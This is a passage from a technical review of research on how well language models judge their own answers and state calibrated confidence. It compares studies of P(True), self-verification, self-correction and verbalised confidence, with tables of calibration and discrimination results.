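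On mathematical problems, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, provided the model reasoned in writing before giving a score. The absolute gap showed no similar trend. The relative gap therefore supports the inference that judging improves faster than answering, but the absolute gap, which is also a reasonable measure, does not. Song and colleagues prefer the relative gap because an accurate model's remaining errors are likely to be subtle. This is a fair reason to credit the larger models, but it builds the difficulty of the errors into the measure.

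One of their scoring methods directly uses the probability of "Correct", which makes it essentially the same as P(True). This method was less reliable than written reasoning, and even some medium-sized models, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, gained nothing from it.

The results on trivia seem to contradict Kadavath et al. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Accuracy rose from 13.9% with 1.5 billion parameters to 41.5% with 72 billion, but the gap stayed below one point in every model. They suggest that a model either has the fact or doesn't, so checking its answer adds little.

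The two experiments test different abilities, however. The generation-verification gap measures whether a model can choose the best of its answers to the *same* question. When Kadavath and colleagues kept only answers with P(True) above 0.5, they could also discard entire questions that were hard for the model. A model may be able to identify which trivia questions it is likely to get wrong and still be unable to pick the right name from its own guesses. Telling easy questions from hard ones helps a user decide whether to trust an answer, even when it doesn't improve the answers.

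Checking an answer can also be too hard for a small model. Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution takes only a few simple rules. The Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters gained 17 points over a starting accuracy of 8.8%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing.

A model may be able to recognise a fact before it can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. During training, they tested whether each model could state the fact and whether it could accept the right version and reject a wrong one. Recognition always came first. The ability to state the facts usually caught up once the model had seen them often enough, and it caught up sooner in larger models. When training continued on unrelated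 facts, the ability to state the old ones collapsed, while recognition declined more gradually.

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real data. Davidson and colleagues asked them about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When the web had little coverage of the facts, the models could neither state nor recognise them. With more coverage they could recognise facts that they couldn't state, and with the most coverage they could do both. On this evidence, more training opens a gap between recognising and stating obscure facts but closes it for familiar ones, so I wouldn't expect the gap to change steadily with scale.

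When the researchers retrained models on a changed fact, the models stated the new version but accepted both versions as correct. People writing on the web rarely mention that an old fact has stopped being true, so a model asked for P(True) may well endorse an outdated answer. The candidate answers in these tests came from outside the model, so the results are evidence about how models recognize correct answers in general, not about whether they recognize their own mistakes.

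### Newer models checking their own solutions

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) examined how models judge their own solutions, using 37 models and nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic, common sense and factual knowledge. Each judge reasoned in writing before calling a solution correct or incorrect. Their main measure was the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, which Kadavath and colleagues also relied on.

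The margin was smallest when models judged themselves, larger when they judged other models in the same family, and usually largest when they judged models from other families. More accurate models didn't gain more from checking their own work. The newest families in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from it.

Some of this could be the ceiling effect in the last row of the table above, since accurate models have few errors left to remove. But the judging itself also changed. Lu and colleagues found that more accurate models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, though they accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other model families.

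The researchers offer another explanation for the small gains. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models often check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% and 73% of their outputs, respectively, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate check afterwards may find little because the model has already corrected the errors it could detect. This would also explain why Song and colleagues, who tested older base models, found more room for improvement. If so, a model with a small gain may still judge its answers well, but asking it again adds little information.

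*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to generate better answers did not naturally improve its ability to verify them, even on the same task. Training a model only to check its answers, however, significantly improved the answers it gave. This doesn't overturn the trend in Kadavath et al., because larger pretraining runs are a different way of improving a model, but it does show that the two abilities can develop separately.

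### Evidence from self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can go beyond recognising their mistakes and correct them when asked. The models worked on reasoning problems without outside feedback, such as search results or the output of a program. They struggled to correct their answers and sometimes did worse after trying.

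This doesn't necessarily show a lack of self-knowledge, though it is often taken that way, because correcting answers takes more than judging them. A model must detect an error, find a better answer and leave right answers alone. It might correctly classify "James Monroe" as a wrong answer for the third president without being able to produce the right one.

A model that judges its own answers fairly well can still lower its accuracy by revising them. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the model rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 12 of the 80 right ones. Those verdicts have an AUROC of 0.725. If the model then corrects six of the rejected wrong answers but replaces nine of the rejected right answers with wrong ones, accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. A failure to self-correct is therefore weak evidence about how well P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones.

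Later studies reached more mixed conclusions than the title of Huang and colleagues' paper suggests. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction on complex tasks, both with and without outside information, though outside information gave steadier results. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the task, so the question has no general yes-or-no answer.

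*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that the models could recover, even without special training in reasoning. But the models were not inclined to make these errors themselves, so the errors are closer to the wrong options written by people, which Kadavath and colleagues expected to be easier to reject.

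*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) ran a more direct test, in which the model didn't have to find a new answer. It had a model generate several answers, showed it all of them, asked it to pick the best, and compared that choice with an answer picked at random. Models struggled to tell which of their own answers were better. The study sampled at a low temperature, so the candidates were all highly probable and would seldom have included the unlikely answers that a model could most easily reject. Kadavath and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which makes the test easier.

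### Do models favour their own mistakes?

A model could accept its own wrong answers because it is lenient towards all answers, or because the blind spots that produced the errors also keep it from noticing them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separated these explanations using medical questions about images. Each of six models judged wrong answers from all six, with the same prompt and without being told which model had written each answer. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the judges were and how convincing the errors were.

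All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. A model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% of its own at the low end of that range and 68% at the high end. Because the judge wasn't told which model had written each answer, a preference for answers labeled as its own can't explain this. More likely, whatever led the model to the wrong answer also leads it to judge that answer correct.

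*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well stronger models judge each step of solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It was also worst at finding errors in its own work. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

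This agrees with the finding in Kadavath et al. that weaker models' answers are easier to judge, and *Variation in Verification* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. It paired 15 judges with 15 generators. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves and make other obvious errors, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound.

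As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder for them to detect. In the Anthropic models, judgment improved enough to outweigh this difficulty. Song and colleagues also found that gains were larger with stronger judges and smaller with stronger generators, so the direction of both effects is well supported. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the models and the task.

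### P(True) in recent models

Recent tests of P(True) disagree on how well it discriminates. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) asked several models to assess their own answers to GSM8k and TriviaQA. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was high. Kadavath and colleagues found much the same pattern with their six fixed examples.

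*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that P(True) performed far worse on questions about tables of data. Its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.61 in three models, little better than guessing. For Gemini it was 0.507, compared with 0.812 when the model stated its confidence as a number. Gemini evidently had useful information about which answers were right that the True/False question did not elicit.

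Kapikiran and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the missing one, since their True/False prompt contained no worked examples. They had five models write answers to questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA. The table shows averages across the three datasets, weighted equally.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | AUROC of P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Not public | 54% | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 53% | 0.50 |
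| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 47% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | About 4 billion | 35% | 0.68 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 billion | 31% | 0.63 |

AUROC didn't rise with accuracy or size. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that small models can judge their own answers about as well as large ones, which challenges the idea that self-evaluation improves with scale. But the models differ in family and training as well as size, so this is not a controlled test like the one in Kadavath et al. The study also measured only discrimination, although it calls AUROC a measure of calibration.

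The prompt is also a problem because the researchers asked whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a true but unhelpful answer might deserve a "No". The AUROC of 0.50 for GPT-OSS-120B probably reflects how they asked, not a complete lack of self-knowledge. On the medical questions in MedMCQA, the probabilities the same model assigned to its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.74.

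Kapikiran and colleagues also compared judging a candidate answer alone with judging it beside the model's other samples. They tested five models on three question sets, and showing the other samples raised AUROC in seven of the 15 pairings and lowered it in eight. The clear benefit Kadavath and colleagues saw on short answers may therefore depend on including worked examples in the prompt or on using base models.

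## Asking chat models for a number: Tian et al. (2023)

Users of a chat assistant can rarely see its P(True), but they can ask it how sure it is. Lin et al. (2022) believed they were the first to show a model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers, but they had to train GPT-3 to do it.

They expected training to be necessary because different tasks are hard for people and for models. GPT-3 did better than most people on a quiz about computer security and much worse at multiplying three small numbers. If it copied the confidence of human writers, it would be overconfident in its arithmetic.

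To build the training data, the team sorted addition and subtraction problems into narrow types, such as sums with a given number of digits, and had GPT-3 answer 100 of each. Its accuracy on each type became the target confidence for every answer of that type. If GPT-3 got 61 of the 100 right, the team labelled all 100 answers 61%, including the wrong ones. GPT-3 could therefore learn from the labels how hard each type of problem was for it, but not which of its answers were wrong. In another version, it learned to express its confidence with one of five words, from "lowest" to "highest", which worked about as well as numbers.

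The training carried over only partly to new problems. On questions with several right answers, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen from the training problems. On multiplication and division problems, the constant did just as well, scoring 0.153 to the trained model's 0.155.

Without training, GPT-3 needed many worked examples in its prompt to state well-calibrated confidence. With only a few, it was visibly miscalibrated. Its calibration began to improve at 25 examples and came close to the trained model's at 50. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already had information about which answers were likely to be right, and that the examples showed it how to use that information.

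### Asking without training

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked chat models to state their confidence as a number. Earlier work suggested that RLHF had made token probabilities unreliable, and the team's own comparison of Llama 2 before and after RLHF mostly supported this. The companies behind the most popular chat models also often withheld token probabilities from outsiders.

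Tian et al. tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. The models wrote short answers without seeing any options, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference. The main prompts, in condensed form, were as follows.

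```
One guess:     Give your best guess and the probability
               (0.0 to 1.0) that it is right.

Four guesses:  Give your 4 best guesses, each with a
               probability (0.0 to 1.0) of being right.

Phrase:        Give your best guess and describe how likely
               it is to be right with one of these phrases:
               Almost certain, Likely, ..., Almost no chance.
```

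The full prompts also specified the reply format, with placeholders for the guess and the probability. They included no example questions with answers, so they count as zero-shot.

Suppose a model given the four-guess prompt is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra (0.70), Sydney (0.20), Melbourne (0.05) and Perth (0.01). Its top guess, Canberra, is taken as its answer, and 0.70 as its confidence. Tian et al. converted phrases expressing confidence into numbers using a social media survey in which 123 people had said what probability each phrase suggested to them.

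Tian et al. sampled ten answers to each question and used the share with the most common meaning as a substitute for token probability. Doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference.

This substitute was less accurate for the Claude models, because the team kept their default sampling setting. That setting draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 70%. A token with a probability of 0.75 would therefore come up every time, and the answer frequencies would overstate the model's confidence.

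### One guess or four

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for the two OpenAI models, without any adjustment on labelled data.

| Source of confidence | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, SciQ | GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, TriviaQA | GPT-4, SciQ | GPT-4, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess, with a number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
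| Two guesses, with numbers | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.315 |
| Four guesses, with numbers | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| One guess, with a phrase | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |

Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than answer frequency in every column. But asking GPT-3.5 for one guess and a confidence number halved the error only on TriviaQA. The reduction was 9% on SciQ and 14% on TruthfulQA. Asking for four guesses reduced the error by 61% on TriviaQA, 75% on SciQ and 55% on TruthfulQA. The paper's headline claim, that stated confidence often halves calibration error, therefore depends heavily on asking for several guesses.

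Asking for alternative answers helps most when a model is overconfident. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's calibration error was only 0.024 with one guess, and asking for four guesses raised it to 0.041.

Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology experiments in which people became less overconfident when they considered how they might be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar benefit when they showed a model several of its own samples before it judged one of them.

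However, the order of the reply complicates the comparison with people. In the four-guess format, the model writes its first guess and that guess's probability before the second guess, so the improvement can't come from rereading the alternatives. The team also tried having GPT-3.5 list all four guesses first and give the probabilities in a second reply, which was worse on SciQ (0.130) and TruthfulQA (0.270). A more likely explanation is that when the prompt asks for four probabilities, the model gives the first guess a lower one to leave some probability for the other three, even though the prompt doesn't require them to add up to 1.

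*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) calculates this sharing of confidence explicitly. The method has the model generate rival answers, collects its confidence in each, and divides the original confidence by the total if that total is above 1. If a model gives one answer 0.9 but its confidences in the competing answers total 1.8, the corrected confidence is 0.5.

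Lower confidence isn't necessarily better judgment. Tian and colleagues also report results after temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidences with one fitted number, β. For a right-or-wrong judgment, the adjusted confidence is

p′ = p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)

With β = 0.5, for example, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it corrects general overconfidence without improving discrimination. After scaling, GPT-3.5's Brier score was 0.214 with one guess and 0.209 with four on SciQ, and 0.138 and 0.144 on TriviaQA. GPT-4 did worse on SciQ with four guesses (0.185) than with one (0.165). So four guesses seem to help mainly by lowering confidence to a more suitable level, which is useful when there are no labelled answers to fit β.

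*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output. No method was best in every setting, but those that compared candidate answers generally did well, which supports the general idea behind asking for alternatives.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to explain its reasoning first, did not noticeably help in any of the three forms that Tian and colleagues tried with GPT-3.5. When the model gave its answer and its confidence in separate replies, the errors on the three datasets were 0.110, 0.323 and 0.419 with an explanation and 0.131, 0.340 and 0.431 without one. All six are higher than the errors when it gave both in a single reply. But this prompt requested only one sentence of explanation, and the questions mostly tested factual recall, so the experiment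 is weak evidence about longer reasoning.

### Phrases instead of numbers

Tian and colleagues conclude that models can express uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words. Their results support this for the four-guess prompt, but with only one guess, phrases were better calibrated than numbers on SciQ and TruthfulQA for both OpenAI models.

The survey values are a weak point because a model may not use a phrase the way people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models rank probability words much as people do but are not calibrated in the same way. Tian and colleagues also tried replacing the survey values with measured ones. If 60% of the answers a model marked "Likely" were right, they counted "Likely" as 0.6. This cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.148 to 0.028 on SciQ and from 0.241 to 0.082 on TruthfulQA, but it required labelled answers to most of the questions.

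Another approach is to let the model hedge in its own words. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A second model read each response and scored how uncertain it sounded. These scores had better calibration and discrimination than stated numbers or token probabilities. For small models, some of the discrimination was accidental, because they often ignored the instructions and the second model scored those responses, many of which were wrong, as uncertain.

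### Limits of the result

The large errors on TruthfulQA matter because its questions target misconceptions a user might share. Even with four guesses, ECE was about 0.2 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 0.23 for Llama 2, 0.27 for Claude 2 and 0.37 for Claude 1. The OpenAI models used less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, but their confidence didn't drop enough to match the difficulty.

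Stated confidence also did not always rank answers better than answer frequency did. The paper measures ranking with what it calls AUC, which sorts answers by confidence and averages the accuracy of the most confident answers over every possible cutoff. This is a different measure from the AUROC used elsewhere, and it also rises when a model gets more answers right. For Claude 1, answer frequency scored 0.915 on TriviaQA and 0.786 on SciQ, compared with 0.839 and 0.663 for one guess with a stated confidence. Some of this gap could come from better answers, since taking the most common of ten replies can raise accuracy. For Claude 2, stated confidence ranked answers better on all three datasets. Tian and colleagues leave open why the models differed so much in this skill.

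Some of the scores aren't purely zero-shot. Temperature scaling used a fifth of the labelled questions to fit β, and the paper reports Brier scores only after this adjustment. Measuring the values for phrases took up to four-fifths of the questions. The unadjusted ECE figures in the table above are the fairest evidence of the calibration a user could get just by asking.

The study also included a version of P(True), but only for GPT-3.5. Its ECE was 0.164 on TriviaQA, 0.312 on SciQ and 0.470 on TruthfulQA, worse than answer frequency each time. Kadavath et al. got their good results from base models with worked examples in the prompt, while GPT-3.5 is a chat model and had no examples, so these results don't refute theirs. Sampling the verdicts also made P(True) less precise, since a few samples can't distinguish a probability of 0.97 from one of 0.99.

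All the questions had short factual answers. Xiong and colleagues, who tested a wider range of tasks, were much less impressed by stated numbers.

### Whether the advantage has lasted

Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement between samples. In studies from 2026, stated confidence still usually has the lower calibration error of the two. Its advantage over token probability is much less consistent.

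*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* by Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) gives the clearest support. It tested seven open models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, on judging whether students' science answers met specific marking criteria. Each model also stated its confidence from 1 to 10. The average ECE was 0.166 for stated confidence, 0.229 for agreement among five samples and 0.235 for the token probability of the verdict. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE on all three datasets, for both the small and the large models.

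Discrimination was less impressive. In the larger models, token probability had a higher average AUROC than stated confidence on two of the three datasets, and every average was below 0.66. Of the stated confidences and token probabilities combined, 86% were above 0.8, although the models were right only about 70% to 78% of the time. Even in the best runs, a school that wanted at most 5% of automatic grades to be wrong could have automated only 11% to 20% of the decisions.

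In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models score texts for qualities such as politeness and formality, and counted a score as right if it was close enough to the human rating. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement between repeated scores in seven of the eight models. But in all four open models, the token probability of the score had a much lower ECE than either of these.

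Token probability was not necessarily better at identifying wrong scores. Several nearby numbers can count as right, and splitting the probability among them lowers a confidence that would otherwise be too high. Recalibrating each signal on labelled data largely removed token probability's advantage. For one Qwen2.5 model, the Brier scores were then 0.211 for token probability and 0.215 for stated confidence. For a small DeepSeek model, stated confidence was better, at 0.157 compared with 0.170.

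The same study shows how miscalibrated confidence can mislead a researcher. GPT-5-nano rated sentences from meetings of the US Federal Reserve by whether they favoured tighter monetary policy, and the team measured how strongly the ratings moved with inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human ratings and 0.048 with the model's. Keeping only the sentences the model rated with over 90% confidence reduced the model's slope to 0.026, further from the human result.

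*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) also used TriviaQA, with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.94 for Claude and 0.96 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 for agreement with three further samples. Agreement did worse partly because, for six of the models' 17 wrong answers, all three extra samples gave the same wrong answer. Each model made fewer than ten errors on 99 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

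The advantage disappeared on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared the signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, followed by stated confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19. The margins of error were too wide to establish which signal was best, and stated confidence was readable for only 39 of the questions.

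The next table lists the calibration errors from these four studies. The errors are comparable only within a row, because the tasks and methods differ between rows.

| Task and models | Stated confidence | Agreement between samples | Token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading, seven open models | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 | – |
| Scoring texts, four open models | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
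| Trivia, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.05 | 0.14 | – | 0.07 |
| Trivia, DeepSeek Flash | 0.03 | 0.06 | – | 0.13 |
| Graduate science, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.32 | 0.30 | – | 0.39 |

P(True) had a higher error than stated confidence in every row that includes both. In the two trivia rows, however, "P(True)" was also a number the model wrote, in a second reply, so the difference there shows the effect of asking again in different words. Meyer and colleagues found that rewording the question about a fixed answer moved 4% to 9% of the confidences across a cutoff of 0.8.

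Tian and colleagues didn't test whether size improves stated confidence. Tao and colleagues came closer by comparing Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger models' stated confidence was generally better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the gains levelled off, and an 8-billion-parameter model was already competitive. The smallest models were often close to guessing. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and also found that scale generally helped, but its most accurate model was not its best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

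## Overconfidence in stated numbers: Xiong et al. (2023)

Tian and colleagues tested chat models' stated confidence only on factual recall. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested it on arithmetic and reasoning in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* and found that models were usually far too confident. For most models, stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

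The study tested five models: GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the chat version of Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), and Vicuna (13 billion parameters), which is built on Meta's original Llama. It used eight sets of questions. GSM8k and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, while one set involves working out dates and another involves counting objects. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that combine several everyday facts, and another set involves judging whether statements about sport are plausible. The last two are the professional law and business ethics sections of MMLU.

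In their plain prompt, Xiong and colleagues asked the model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%, and told it to give no explanation. They compared this prompt with four others, which are condensed here.

```
Chain of thought:  Analyse the question step by step, then give
                   an answer and a confidence.

Self-probing:      (in a new session) Here are a question and a
                   possible answer. How likely is it to be right?

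Multi-step:        Split the problem into steps and give a
                   confidence for each, then answer.

Several guesses:   Give your best guesses, each with the
                   probability that it is right.
```

Self-probing resembles P(True), except that the model writes its confidence as a number. For the multi-step prompt, Xiong et al. multiplied the confidences for the steps, so five steps at 95% each give 77% overall. The last prompt comes from Tian and colleagues.

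### High numbers in multiples of five

With the plain prompt, the models mostly gave confidence values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether their answers were right or wrong. The table shows the results averaged over all eight question sets, and separately for GSM8k and law.

| Model | ECE, average | AUROC, average | ECE, GSM8k | AUROC, GSM8k | ECE, law | AUROC, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
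| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 0.520 | 0.513 | 0.827 | 0.512 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Vicuna (13 billion) | 0.461 | 0.525 | 0.760 | 0.521 | 0.452 | 0.526 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 0.436 | 0.564 | 0.718 | 0.588 | 0.422 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.443 | 0.505 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 | 0.310 | 0.810 | 0.173 | 0.609 |

Xiong and colleagues treated an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25 or an AUROC below 0.6 as a serious shortfall. Only GPT-4 avoided both on average. Its AUROC still ranged from 0.52 on counting objects to 0.81 on GSM8k.

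The researchers conclude that calibration and discrimination improve as "model capacity scales". The more capable models did better, but the order doesn't follow parameter count. GPT-3 has more than 13 times as many parameters as Vicuna and did worse on both measures. Llama 2 had a slightly higher average AUROC than GPT-3.5, but also a higher calibration error. Like other comparisons across developers, this one can't isolate the effect of size.

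### Better prompts mostly made the answers better

The other prompts often reduced calibration error, but they did less for discrimination. The results for chain of thought with GPT-3.5 show why. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding accuracy to ECE therefore recovers the average confidence. (If the model is underconfident at some levels, the sum is an upper limit.)

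| Questions | Accuracy + ECE, plain prompt | Accuracy + ECE, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 28 + 66 = 94% | 80 + 10 = 90% |
| Dates | 47 + 48 = 95% | 73 + 23 = 96% |
| StrategyQA | 66 + 26 = 92% | 68 + 22 = 90% |
| Law | 46 + 44 = 90% | 52 + 37 = 89% |
| Business ethics | 67 + 23 = 90% | 61 + 30 = 91% |

The sum of accuracy and calibration error hardly changes when GPT-3.5 explains its reasoning. On GSM8k, accuracy rose by 52 percentage points and calibration error fell by 56, while AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. On business ethics, accuracy fell by 6 points and calibration error rose by 7. GPT-3.5 seems to have stated roughly the same confidence throughout, so its calibration depended on how often it was right. Xiong and colleagues reach the same conclusion about chain of thought. With that prompt, GPT-4 got 93.6% of GSM8k right and stated 100% confidence in every answer, so its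 ECE was low (0.064) but its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The multi-step prompt lowered GPT-3.5's confidence, but not selectively on wrong answers. On law, the calibration error fell from 0.37 with ordinary chain of thought to 0.27, while AUROC stayed at 0.49. On GSM8k, the error rose from 0.10 to 0.22, probably because multiplying the confidences of the steps gave an overall confidence below the model's 76% accuracy.

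No prompt was best in every test. Asking for several guesses worked best overall with GPT-3.5, and self-probing gave the most consistent gains with GPT-4. Average AUROC was still much closer to chance than to perfect discrimination.

### Agreement between samples

Sampling repeated answers detected errors better than asking the model for its confidence once. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question with chain of thought, sampled five more answers, and used the share that matched the original as the confidence in the original. Average AUROC over five sets of questions was 0.73, compared with 0.56 for a single stated confidence. ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.19.

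Some tasks benefited much more than others. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93 on GSM8k, but only from 0.60 to 0.61 on StrategyQA, and it reached only 0.66 on law. One likely reason is that faulty calculations produce many different wrong numbers, so the samples differ. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong samples are more likely to match by chance.

The team also added a random wrong answer to the question, as in "I vaguely remember the answer is...", on the idea that a model would abandon an uncertain answer more readily than a confident one. Average AUROC was 0.70, slightly below the 0.73 from simply asking again.

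Xiong et al. also combined sampling with stated guesses. They asked GPT-4 for several guesses in each of five replies and estimated probabilities from how often one guess ranked above another. This reduced the average ECE from 0.120 for simple agreement to 0.069, but again barely improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.669 to 0.676.

### How the results fit with Tian et al.

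Tian et al. and Xiong et al. found overlapping calibration errors when models gave a single guess, although Tian et al. present stated confidence as an improvement on the alternatives and Xiong et al. doubt its reliability. Both teams used very similar prompts for this test, asking for only an answer and a number, with no explanation. In Tian et al., GPT-3.5's error was 0.234 on SciQ, the same as its error on business ethics in Xiong et al. Its error on TruthfulQA was 0.389, also within Xiong et al.'s range of 0.224 to 0.660.

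The exception was TriviaQA, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had low calibration errors. Habitually stating 90% confidence is not far wrong when a model gets most answers right, as these did on trivia. The ban on explanations also matters less for factual recall. On GSM8k, it prevented GPT-3.5 from working through the problems, and only 28% of its answers were right.

The teams also compared stated confidence with different standards. Tian and colleagues mainly used answer frequency. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's stated numbers were better calibrated than its answer frequencies but still badly overconfident. Xiong and colleagues focused more on how far stated confidence fell short of perfect calibration and how little it improved on chance.

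When Xiong et al. compared stated confidence with agreement between samples, agreement performed better. But their samples included written reasoning, and the largest gain was in arithmetic, which Tian and colleagues didn't test. They compared stated confidence with token probabilities only for GPT-3, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522 and token probability 0.605. GPT-3 was the weakest model in the study at stating its confidence, so this result doesn't contradict the claim that later chat models do better with stated numbers.

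The measures of discrimination also differ, since the AUC in Tian et al. rises with accuracy. GPT-3.5's AUC of 0.879 on TriviaQA may therefore be high largely because the model answered many questions correctly. It isn't evidence that the same model should have had a high AUROC on law or StrategyQA.

Stated confidence can be better calibrated than the frequency of sampled answers and still be much too high. Tian et al. is a reasonable guide for choosing between signals for a trivia application, but Xiong et al. is more relevant to deciding whether to trust a chat model's "95%" on a legal question.

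### Do models copy the way people state confidence?

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating people. They cite earlier work that found similar patterns in the text used to train such models, and note that most expressions of uncertainty in this text come from people, who often state it inaccurately.

Imitation of human writing is a good explanation for the round numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people communicate uncertainty. People treat multiples of five as round, and often say "50" for 47. They also use round numbers when they don't know the exact value or don't want to commit to it, whereas "52" implies precision. A model that learned from human writing would naturally write 85% or 90% more often than 87%.

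Imitation doesn't explain the high numbers as easily. People also say "50%" and "20%", so a model that copied their habits well would use low numbers for questions that were hard for it. The model could be copying a narrower habit, such as sounding sure when answering, or the high numbers could come from post-training. Xiong and colleagues didn't test these explanations against one another, for example by comparing base models with their post-trained versions.

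One of their smaller experiments counts against a simple version of the idea, in which the model imitates particular kinds of speaker. They told GPT-3.5 that it was either "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT". The cautious one should then have stated lower confidence, but the two distributions of stated confidence were almost the same, and so were the ECEs (0.274 for confident, 0.281 for cautious).

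### Changing the scale

Newer models still favour a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models questions from MMLU, GSM8k and TruthfulQA, with no worked examples, and asked for an answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its responses. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers.

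Both models were overconfident at the value they stated most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42% of the questions, and 85% of those answers were right.

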